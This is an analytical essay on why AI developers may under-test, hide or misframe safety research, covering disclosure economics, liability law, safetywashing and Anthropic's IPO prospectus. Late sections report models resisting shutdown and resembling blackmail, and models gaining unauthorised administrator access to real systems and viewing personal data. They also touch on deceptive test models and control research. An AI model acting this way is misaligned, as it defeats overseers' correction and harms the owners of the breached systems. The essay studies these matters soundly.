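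In the example with three kinds of model, suppose that only half of all developers have tested theirs, and that those with safe or middling results publish them. Among the developers who stay silent, three have untested models for every one who knows its model is dangerous. An untested model is worth 60 on average and a dangerous one 30, so buyers pay a silent developer 52.5. The developer of a dangerous model gains 22.5 by staying silent, at its buyers' expense. Developers of untested models lose 7.5 each, because buyers suspect them of hiding bad results. They would like to prove that they don't know whether their models are dangerous, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify this.

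Hiding findings becomes less profitable as testing becomes more common. If nine in ten developers had tested, the models without published results would include three known dangerous ones for every untested one, and buyers would pay only 37.5 for them. A developer that skips a test its competitors all publish will arouse suspicion. When a danger is new and has no customary test, buyers can infer much less from a developer's silence.

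Unraveling also fails when the danger falls on someone other than the buyer. If an AI model helps strangers commit fraud, its customers may pay 90 for the safe, the middling and the dangerous version alike. A developer with good results then gains nothing by publishing them, so buyers and everyone else learn nothing from its silence. Publishing bad results could attract regulators or lawsuits. Some customers do care about strangers, and to that extent silence still reduces what they will pay. Polinsky and Shavell consider only harm to buyers, so their qualified case for leaving disclosure to the market does not apply to most of the dangers that worry governments.

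Companies have more reason to disclose a danger that users can avoid. A warning to take a drug only with meals makes the drug more valuable to those who hear it. Polinsky and Shavell expect firms to disclose more in such cases, though firms would still hide a sufficiently bad result. By the same logic, a developer might tell programmers to back up their files before using its coding assistant, but withhold a finding that the assistant makes them worse programmers.

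### Choosing not to know

A law that requires companies to publish whatever they know about their products' dangers gives them a reason not to find out. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) write that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". Without such a law, buyers may read silence as a sign of bad results, so a seller that can test cheaply might as well do so. With the law in force, a silent seller is one that has no results, so buyers no longer take its silence as a bad sign.

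In the example, suppose half of the developers can test for 5 and the other half for 25. If disclosure is voluntary, a developer that tests has an equal chance of getting 90, 60 or 52.5, which is what buyers pay when a developer discloses nothing. That averages 67.5, while a developer that does not test gets 52.5. Testing therefore brings in 15, enough to cover a cost of 5 but not 25. If disclosure is mandatory, a developer that tests gets 90, 60 or 30, which averages 60. A developer that does not test also gets 60, because buyers no longer suspect it of hiding a bad result. Since testing no longer brings in anything extra, nobody tests, and buyers learn less than they did before the law.

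That does not make voluntary disclosure better. The extra 15 that persuades developers to test comes from buyers and untested competitors, and society gains only if somebody acts on the results. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, society gains because more people buy a product that turns out to be safe and fewer buy one that turns out to be dangerous.

Suppose a firm is the only seller of a product that costs nothing to make and has ten potential buyers, whose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The product will do each user harm worth either 2 or 6, with equal probability. By Polinsky and Shavell's formulas, finding out which is worth 2 to society but only 1 to a firm that must publish the result. If the test cost 1.5, the firm would not run it, although society would gain from it. The firm's gain is half of society's whenever demand follows a straight line, as it does here, because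 a single seller's profit is then half of what the product could be worth to society. So companies can have too little reason to test even when their own customers suffer all of the harm.

If the firm is allowed to hide a bad result, the same test is worth at least 3.5 to it, because it profits from good news and loses much less from bad news. It will pay 1.5 for the test and tell buyers if the product is safe. But it would also pay 3 for a test worth only 2 to society. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and favored mandatory disclosure for sellers. Polinsky and Shavell later concluded that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better, since the extra incentive under voluntary disclosure may make up for the value that firms cannot capture. They found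 no simple condition that determines which is better.

Much also depends on what a company suspects before it tests. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome when owners already know more about their assets than buyers do. A developer whose engineers have seen worrying behavior has more to fear from a proper study than one that expects good news. But Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms have such hunches, people will take a failure to test as a sign of above-average danger.

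A duty to test avoids the problem. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should also make them publish the results, because the threat of disclosure could no longer discourage testing. Real regulators know too little to control testing this well. They cannot easily see what a test costs a company, and they have to specify which tests to do. American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test whether their products resisted a flame for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and they did not have to test whether the smoke was poisonous. A company can still choose to stay ignorant of any danger that the rules leave out.

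### Liability can punish knowledge

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm its product does, however careful the company was. This should remove the motive for secrecy, because buyers who expect full compensation don't mind the danger, so the company loses no sales by admitting to it. The company also wants to know how dangerous the product is, because it will be paying for the accidents. Negligence rules work less well, because a company that has taken reasonable care in making the product owes nothing. Buyers then bear the remaining risk, which again gives the company a reason to hide it.

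Polinsky and Shavell, who make this comparison, assume that victims can show what harmed them. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, describes what happens when they cannot. Someone who worked with a toxic chemical may develop cancer decades later, and many other things could have caused it. American courts expect the victim to produce scientific research showing that the chemical can cause the illness. The manufacturer is usually in the best position to do that research, and if it does none, the victim will probably lose.

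Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance". The counterpart is a "penalty for knowledge", because a manufacturer that investigates and finds a danger has produced evidence for the people who will sue it. Some states protect companies that did all the research the science of the time allowed. But a careful company cannot count on this protection, because the victims' lawyers often choose where to sue, and a jury may decide that the research fell slightly short.

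The incentive not to test can be strong. Suppose a product has a 30 percent chance of causing harm worth 100. A test costs 3, and removing any danger it finds costs another 20. Testing and repairing would cost 9 on average and prevent an average of 30 in harm. But if victims of an untested product can prove their case only one time in twenty, a company that doesn't test expects to pay just 1.5. If the test results would let victims win 60 percent of the time, the company's worst choice is to test and leave any danger it finds unrepaired, which would cost an average of 21, including the test.

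If the company always had to pay for the harm it caused, not testing would cost it 30 on average, so it would test. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If it had only 25 to lose, not testing would cost it 7.5 on average, which is less than the cost of testing and repairing. This limit matters most for rare and very large harms, where a developer's assets might cover only a small part of the damage.

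Wagner's argument concerns harms that appear late and have many possible causes. It therefore applies more to AI that keeps young people from finding a first job than to a coding assistant that deletes files. Those young people would find it very hard to prove that AI was responsible without large studies, and only a developer has the data to do them.

### Chemicals and drugs

In 1984 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, examined how much anyone knew about the toxicity of different kinds of substances. Wagner reports its estimates:

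| Type of substance | No toxicity data | Enough data for a full health assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 25% | 18% |
| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 38% | 10% |
| Food additives | 46% | 5% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% | 2% |
| Other chemicals in commerce | 76–82% | 0% |

The last row covers about 48,500 chemicals, most of which companies could sell without testing them. Drugs and pesticides generally needed testing and official approval before sale. Even so, a quarter of the substances used in drugs had no toxicity data, and critics complained about the quality of companies' tests.

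The main law on industrial chemicals emphasized reporting over testing. As Wagner describes the rules in the 1990s, companies had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) any evidence of harm they had. To make a company test a chemical, the agency had to find that existing data were insufficient, and that either the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or people would be exposed to a lot of it. The agency therefore often needed some evidence of danger before it could require more. A company that reported a worrying result could expect demands for further tests or limits on sales, while one with nothing to report would probably escape attention. Only about 17 percent of the notices companies filed for new chemicals included any information about long-term safety. By 1989, the agency's testing program had received complete data for only six chemicals.

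Cost explains part of the difference. In the mid-1990s, testing whether a single chemical causes cancer cost $2 million to $4 million. But most of these chemicals had not had even a basic first screening, which took only one or two laboratory tests. The Council also found that chemicals produced in quantities of more than a million pounds a year had been tested no more often than the rest. If cost were the only obstacle, companies would probably have tested their biggest products more often.

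Wagner takes the lack of tests as confirmation that manufacturers rationally choose ignorance. The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit ordinary free riding, since a safety test helps every company that sells the same chemical. Wagner acknowledges that nobody seemed to have measured how liability rules affect testing for slow-acting harms. Drugs also differ from industrial chemicals in that people take them on purpose and doctors want evidence that they work. Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that companies will produce safety data just because the law requires them to report what they already know.

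A company can also remain ignorant of a harm without deciding to. Wagner draws on a study of nine companies by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who found that many departments help design a product, so managers may wrongly assume that somebody else has checked its safety. Managers who skip a test may also have moved to another job by the time anyone gets hurt. Some questions were impractical for anyone to answer. For example, showing directly that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would have taken about six million rodents.

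*Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) argues that when the stakes are high, firms also pay to discredit public studies suggesting that their activities are harmful. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) proposes changing liability law so that corporations must investigate the widespread harms they may be causing, as well as disclose what they already know.

### Testing an AI system before release

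Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that has built an AI system and does not know how much harm it will do. The developer can release the system to everyone at once, or first try it on a limited number of users and then decide whether to release it widely. A larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm. The system's price reflects any harm that users expect to suffer themselves, but not external harm, such as fraud or political polarisation, where each user adds a little to the harm everyone suffers. The developer bears only one person's share of this external harm.

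A small example shows how the developer's incentives differ from society's. There are nine households and one developer, and each household would pay 10 for the system. Each user is expected to do external harm of 4 to each of the ten people, or 40 in total. Society should not release the system to everyone right away, since each sale would create 10 in value and 40 in harm. But the developer receives 10 and suffers only 4 per sale, so it releases the system immediately. It would run a trial first only if the expected harm per person were above 10, while society would want one whenever that harm was above 1. In a country of millions, the developer would ignore nearly all of the harm.

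When the developer does run a trial, it makes the trial too large, because it counts only its own share of the harm that exposing people to the system does to outsiders. In the model, the size of the trial depends on the value of learning about the harm divided by the net cost of exposing one more user. If quadrupling the number of users doubles the chance of an answer, a developer whose ratio is twice society's will test on four times as many people as would be best for society, unless a smaller trial would be certain to give an answer. Guerreiro and colleagues also apply the model to red-teaming, in which hired experts look for weaknesses. The finding that trials are too large fits public trials much better, because experts can attack a system in private without exposing anyone else to it.

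Even if a trial confirms that the system does harm of 4 to each person for every user, the developer still wants to release it and society still does not. The model assumes that everyone can see the results, so it explains why developers might skip tests or disregard the results, but not why they would hide them.

Harms that users do not foresee make the problem worse. Suppose the households would pay 12 for the system if it did not manipulate them, but will pay only 10 because they expect manipulation that costs them 2. If they overlook the manipulation, the developer can charge 12 and will skip the trial as long as the expected external harm is no more than 12 per person, while the threshold for society is still 1.

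Guerreiro and colleagues find that making the developer pay for the harm to others solves the problem if the developer and society agree about the likely harm and the developer can pay for all of it. But they consider it natural to assume that developers are more optimistic than society. They quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who expects serious problems in cybersecurity and biology but believes that the only way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". If the developer in the example sincerely expected harm of 0.5 per person rather than 4, it would expect to pay 4.5 in damages and suffer 0.5 itself. This total of 5 is half the 10 it receives, so it would release the system despite full liability.

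A tax based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm could correct this, but the right tax depends on what the developer privately believes. Developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator decide whether a system needs a trial and how large the trial should be, then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. In their model, this produces the best outcome for society even if a developer cannot pay for all the damage it causes. The procedure resembles drug approval, and regulators of finance and self-driving cars already use similar trials.

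However, this result favors the regulator because Guerreiro and colleagues judge outcomes by society's estimate of the danger, so the regulator in their model cannot be too pessimistic. If the optimistic developer were right, the same rule would hold back a useful product. They also warn that large companies may capture the regulator, that harms are hard to measure and that complying with the rules could stifle innovation. The regulator would also still have to know what to test for, as with the bicycle brakes.

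These problems are reasons to design compulsory tests carefully, but a duty to report is still not an adequate substitute. A law that only made developers report the dangers they had found would put them in the same position as the chemical companies, which had little to report as long as they did not look. Guerreiro and colleagues list mandatory testing, liability for developers and bans on the riskiest systems among the measures proposed in Europe and the United States.

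### OpenAI's economic research

Some former employees of OpenAI say that the company has become reluctant to publish unwelcome results. In December 2025, Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four anonymous people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI had grown more guarded about research on AI's possible damage to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two members of its economic research team leaving. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research there. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

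OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems. Kwon argued that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that people expect it to take responsibility for what happens because it releases AI as well as studying it.

Kwon has a point, since nobody expects a university economist who predicts job losses to prevent them. But the same point explains why a company might prefer not to publish such a prediction. Workers who lose their jobs to AI are mostly not its customers, and employers may even see the savings as a reason to buy it. OpenAI would lose few customers by staying silent about job losses, while a frank study could strengthen the case for regulation.

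The team's place in the company adds to the suspicion. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that Aaron Chatterji, the chief economist who runs the team, reportedly answers to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. Lehane is known for crisis management in politics and business. An economist whose boss manages the company's public image has less freedom than one who reports to a head of research. Under Chatterji, the team published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That finding may well be right, and one favorable study does not show that the team has buried an unfavorable one.

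Miles Brundage's 2024 complaint about OpenAI is more ambiguous. He had been its head of policy research, and he left partly because the limits on publishing had "become too much". Gizmodo quotes him as saying that OpenAI had become so prominent, and people reviewed its work from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every important topic. Such reviews could suppress unfavorable findings, but they could also slow the publication of all research, including favorable findings.

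SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig, who had worked on safety policies and on how models were built and priced, left over the introduction of advertising. Hitzig believed that OpenAI might no longer be interested in some of the bigger problems AI poses for society. Her criticism concerns the company's priorities, so counting her resignation as another case of suppressed research would overstate the evidence.

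The accounts from Cunningham's colleagues and from Brundage make it likely that some researchers at OpenAI felt unable to publish what they wanted. It is unclear from these accounts how many studies the company held back, what those studies found, or whether other developers do the same. Researchers who leave in frustration are more likely to talk to journalists than those who are content, which could make the problem look more common than it is. It could also be undercounted, because outsiders don't know about the studies a company successfully hides.

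OpenAI has also published unfavorable results, such as the lack of improvement on bias tests in its 2022 paper on GPT-3. This is consistent with the theory of disclosure, which does not predict that a company will suppress every unfavorable finding. In the example with three kinds of AI model, developers of middling models publish their results because silence would make buyers suspect something worse. Polinsky and Shavell likewise count a result as favorable if it is better than what people would assume from silence. A developer would therefore publish some embarrassing findings whether or not it was hiding much worse ones. To tell whether it was, outsiders would need to know which studies it had started.

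## Which risk research do developers have reason to pay for?

A company whose chatbot invents facts or leaks confidential files will lose customers, so it has good reason to fix these faults without help from governments or charities. On this view, the market already funds safety. Customers do seem to care about these faults. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites a survey of 820 decision makers from the first half of 2026, in which 55 percent of organisations named reliability and invented answers as their top challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53 percent pointed to privacy and security.

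Those are dangers to the organisations that answered the survey. How much a developer will spend on a piece of risk research depends largely on whom it would protect.

### What customers will pay for

Reliability and following instructions are the easiest kinds of safety to sell. A law firm that finds invented court cases in a draft can see the mistake, and it will pay more for a model that makes fewer of them.

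Customers have reason to pay for protection against only some kinds of misuse. A bank does not want strangers to get account details out of its chatbot, so it will pay for a model that is hard to trick. But the bank loses nothing if someone tricks the same model into explaining how to grow a dangerous virus. Delaney and colleagues note that research on robustness, which means keeping a model's behavior acceptable even when the input is strange or hostile, can help with both problems. It can make it harder to extract advice about biological weapons, and it lets companies sell AI for work where errors are costly. The public may therefore get some protection against catastrophe from research that banks and hospitals pay for. This protection is limited, because someone still has to find out whether the model contains enough information about viruses to be dangerous, which banks don't need to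 know.

Even the people who would suffer in a rare catastrophe have little reason to pay for research on it. Suppose a study would reduce the chance of a disaster by one in a million, and the disaster would cost each of the world's 8 billion people $100,000. The study is worth 10 cents to each person and $800 million in total. A developer with a million customers could raise at most $100,000 from them, and probably much less, because each customer would be just as safe if only the others paid.

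Insurance might give developers a reason to pay for risk research if insurers charged careful developers less. But in a prospectus published in October 2026, Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If developers cannot insure against such an incident, they cannot lower their premiums by studying it.

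Research on slow social effects is no easier for developers to sell. An employer that uses AI instead of hiring junior staff will not favor a model whose developer studied the effect on young people's careers.

### What three developers published

Delaney and colleagues compared incentives like these with the safety research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They looked on the companies' websites and searched an online archive for papers that had certain safety-related terms in the title and a first author from one of the three companies. After reading titles and abstracts, they assigned each of the 80 relevant papers to the subject that fitted it best. They also judged how well each subject served three commercial motives: reputation, regulation and usefulness.

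| Subject | Papers | Likely effect on the developer's business |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may help in designing better models |
| Robustness | 10 | Opens up uses where errors are costly |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | Satisfies regulators and supports claims of safety |
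| Power-seeking by AI | 3 | May make models less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes answers more dependable, though some methods are far from ready |
| Inherently safe designs | 2 | Unlikely to improve current products |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Protects privacy and reputation |
| Deliberately flawed models | 1 | May attract regulation and lawsuits |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Makes AI agents more useful, but nobody knows whom to blame for failures |

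They also found no papers on control, which means preventing a model from doing damage even if it is working against its developer.

The subject with the clearest commercial value has the most papers, as one would expect if companies mainly fund research that pays. But Delaney and colleagues used their own judgment to assess the incentives rather than measuring them, so the match is not an independent test. Interpretability fits this pattern less well, because customers hardly notice it and it helps products only indirectly. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain this better than commercial incentives do.

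The low counts may have other explanations. Control was a new idea in 2024. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and interactions between AI systems, but the team's papers did not count if their titles lacked the search terms or their first authors worked elsewhere. Companies may also keep robustness research to themselves, since publishing a defense can help attackers get around it.

Delaney and colleagues predicted that three subjects would progress slowly without outside money: deliberately flawed models, interactions between AI systems, and inherently safe designs. To study the first, researchers build a small model with a fault such as deceptiveness and test whether safety methods remove it, much as biologists test treatments on mice. If a company learns this way that its products might be unsafe, a court may be more likely to find it negligent when something goes wrong. Wagner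 described this "penalty for knowledge" in the chemical industry.

A proper test of the prediction would repeat the count for later years, using the same search and categories. One later disclosure suggests that legal risk has not entirely stopped developers from looking at alarming behavior. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.

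### When a more capable model looks safer

A company can also appear to invest in safety by doing work it would have done anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general abilities, such as mathematics and common sense, and used principal component analysis to combine each model's 12 scores into a single capability score. This method weights the tests so that the combined score captures as much of the variation between models as possible, in this case about 71 percent.

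Ren and colleagues then checked whether the models with the highest capability scores also ranked highest on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. Some of their results are below, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
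|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have used to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
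| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with general capability. On those benchmarks, a developer can report progress on safety just by training a bigger model. The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at 80 percent looks much like another test of ability.

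One example shows how this can happen by accident. Suppose one model has 90 percent confidence in its answers and is right 90 percent of the time, while another has 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy perfectly. But the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, gives the first model a penalty of 0.09 and the second a penalty of 0.24, only because the first is right more often. Across the language models in the study, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent for the Brier score but only 20.1 percent for a measure of how well confidence matched accuracy.

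Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. One reason for it is public relations. Researchers may also describe ordinary work as safety research to win grants, and readers tend to assume that anything a well-known safety team publishes is about safety. A developer can do this without intending to mislead anyone. Google DeepMind reported results from part of a bias benchmark as a measure of safety, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison.

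These findings weaken the claim that the market funds plenty of safety research. Much of what companies label as safety could be work they needed for better products. This is most likely for learning from human feedback, the largest subject in the count by Delaney and colleagues. Both benchmarks of human preference that Ren and colleagues examined were strongly correlated with capability. Still, some papers on learning from human feedback deal with supervising AI whose work people can no longer check, and those supervision methods were far from being used in any product.

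The same findings also suggest that some problems need less dedicated research. If models get better at avoiding misconceptions as they become more capable, developers will largely solve that problem while pursuing sales, and outside funders can spend their money elsewhere. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to focus on problems that greater capability will not solve. Knowledge useful for weapons is one such problem, and flattery is another. Customers may do little to discourage flattery, since many people like to hear that they are right.

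The benchmark results don't show how much of the money for safety goes to disguised capability research. Half of the benchmarks need not account for half of the spending, and Ren and colleagues did not cover interpretability, the second-largest subject in the count. They also compared finished models with one another. A method that makes a given model more truthful without making it more capable is a real advance in safety, even if scores on the benchmark that measures truthfulness also rise with capability across models.

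### Do developers gain from raising the alarm?

Other critics complain that developers talk about danger too much. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Such warnings can help sell a model, because a company that warns its model could help someone build a weapon is also claiming that the model is very powerful. Warnings can also lead to rules that hurt the company's rivals.

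The second suspicion became prominent in the autumn of 2026, when Amodei and others called for laws to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) had already argued from the left that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

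Critics have suggested several commercial motives. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, erode their commercial advantage. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending so much money.

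A company can profit from rules that cost it money. Suppose new rules cost every developer 10 a year. A small developer that earns only 8 closes, and a large one gains 5 because it picks up customers worth 15. But the outcome depends on which companies the rules cover. Amodei wants rules that apply to all companies at the frontier of AI, including Anthropic, and a rule that slows only the most advanced developers could help cheaper rivals catch up. The effect on Chinese competitors would also depend on whether American law restricted the use of their models.

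Timing alone cannot show why developers spoke up. Models were becoming more dangerous in the same months that competition was growing, so a sincere developer and a cynical one might well have spoken up at the same time. All three companies that Delaney and colleagues studied began with reducing large-scale AI risks as an important aim, so Chinese competition cannot have caused their initial concern.

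The financial explanation fits Anthropic poorly. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that the company had $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. Mills reports that some of its computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. A slowdown could therefore leave it paying for idle machines. An industry-wide slowdown might still help, because each developer could earn money from its current model for longer before having to replace it.

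Even a selfish request for regulation can be good for society. A developer in a race like the one Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe could profit from being believed without exaggerating anything.

### What Anthropic tells investors

If fear sells, we would expect Anthropic to have used it when selling its shares. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) does present safety as part of the company's identity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with a stated public purpose. The company describes this structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. The structure appeals to investors, but it also means that profit will not always come first.

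The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. In the same prospectus, Anthropic promises faster science, much higher economic growth and cures for major diseases. Investors who believe the technology could do so much harm may find it easier to believe in these benefits.

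But the length of the risk section is weak evidence of whether fear attracts investors. Companies have to describe the risks to their business, and a long list also protects them if disappointed shareholders sue. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words for its risk section. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. The prospectus mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and treats most problems with controlling AI as ordinary engineering matters. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. A company that expected fear to raise its share price would have little reason to play down the danger.

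Some of Anthropic's positions have also hurt its business. It would not let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, because those could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. The company also told investors that its views on AI safety could bring political backlash, which could include investigations, selective enforcement of rules and worse treatment in government contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

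These costs make it harder to believe that Anthropic's safety positions are only marketing. But they came from disputes over how governments should use and regulate AI, so they do not show that the company will pay for research that makes its own products look bad. Anthropic acknowledges pressure in the other direction, because its success depends on having the best models. Mills quotes its admission that the models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

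### Warnings and costly studies

A warning reveals little about whether a company is sincere, because an insincere company can easily issue one too. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 6 to a developer. If a developer can earn that reputation with a warning and loses nothing by issuing it, sincere and cynical developers will both do so. If the developer instead has to delay a model and loses 10 by doing so, a cynical developer would lose 4 overall. A sincere developer that also values the reduction in danger at 8 would gain 4, so only the sincere developer would accept the delay.

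Anthropic has announced such a delay. *Anthropic Outlines the AI Legislation Needed for Government Capture* (Sundance, 2026), a hostile post on a conservative blog, quotes the company as postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This is better evidence of sincerity than speeches, but it is not conclusive. Anthropic said it would use the time mainly to make the model behave better and to protect it from theft, and preventing theft also protects the company's most valuable property. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the training would otherwise have started on time.

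A study that others can check can also lose a developer customers. If it finds that one of the developer's models gives dangerous advice in 3 percent of conversations, customers have a reason to switch to a competitor. A warning that AI could be catastrophic gives them no such reason, because it applies to every developer's products. Developers may therefore produce too many general warnings and too few specific studies, so the two complaints about them can both be right.

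Anthropic's prospectus makes a specific and embarrassing disclosure that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other parties' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Mills, one model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator control, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. The owners of those systems can check whether the break-ins happened. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight, but that claim is much harder to check without the company's records.

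AI may soon make such studies cheaper, which would give developers a selfish reason to fund more of them. But Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models increasingly carry out its safety research, and that misbehaving models could undermine this work. A study by a model that might be hiding its own faults would need more outside checking than an ordinary one.

Outside evaluators working inside the developers may do some of the checking. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept such evaluators even if other developers don't, but will take the other steps to slow development only if the whole industry does. How much the evaluators add will depend on who pays them. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may write safety tests that are too easy, and that outside testers may also be too lenient in order to keep clients, as some financial auditors have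 been. They suggest that governments and philanthropists support work on safety tests regardless of how much companies spend on it.

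## How has the share of AI papers about safety changed?

The share of papers about safety at three leading AI conferences rose from about 0.3 percent in 2019 to about 8 percent in 2026. Across all published AI research, the share is around 2 or 3 percent. The conference figures and the overall figure come from different counts, which cover different papers and define safety differently.

### All AI research in English

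The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, draws on a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles. According to its *Still a drop in the bucket*, about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety were published from 2018 to 2023. The yearly number roughly quadrupled, growing by 312 percent, but these articles made up only about 2 percent of AI research over the whole period.

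ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines the field broadly, as research on making AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes work on handling unusual inputs, explaining a system's decisions and removing unwanted bias, such as gender bias in hiring software. The definition leaves out most research on privacy and public policy, as well as research on AI's indirect effects on society, such as whether it might destabilise governments.

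To apply this definition, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked which ones were about safety. They then wrote 83 simple rules, mostly based on keywords, used the rules to label thousands of articles, and trained a classifier on those labels. ETO's *Documentation* reports that, in a test on articles people had labelled, the classifier found about 80 percent of the safety articles, and about 73 percent of the articles it picked out were about safety.

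If the same rates held for the whole database, about 12,000 of the 45,000 articles would not belong, and the classifier would have missed about 8,000 that did, so the true total would be about 41,000. The errors could be worse, because the labelled sample came partly from safety conferences. Safety articles are rarer in AI research generally, so false positives probably make up a larger share of what the classifier finds there. People have trouble with the definition too. Other researchers who independently labelled 256 of the articles agreed with the original label only 75 percent of the time.

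ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, an earlier edition, found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, also about 2 percent of AI research. Safety's share could have risen considerably within each period even though the two percentages match, because each is a rounded average over six years.

Growth rates by country suggest that the share rose. ETO's online Almanac, which now covers 2019 to 2024, publishes these figures for both safety research and all AI research. The last column below shows each country's safety articles as a share of its AI articles.

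| Country | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles | Safety share, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 35% | 4.5% |
| China | 365% | 119% | 1.5% |
| India | 1,481% | 212% | 1.2% |
| Germany | 139% | 43% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 48% | 3.2% |

The number of safety articles grew faster than the number of AI articles in all nine countries for which the Almanac lists both figures. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of AI articles about safety roughly doubled in China and rose by almost a quarter in the United States.

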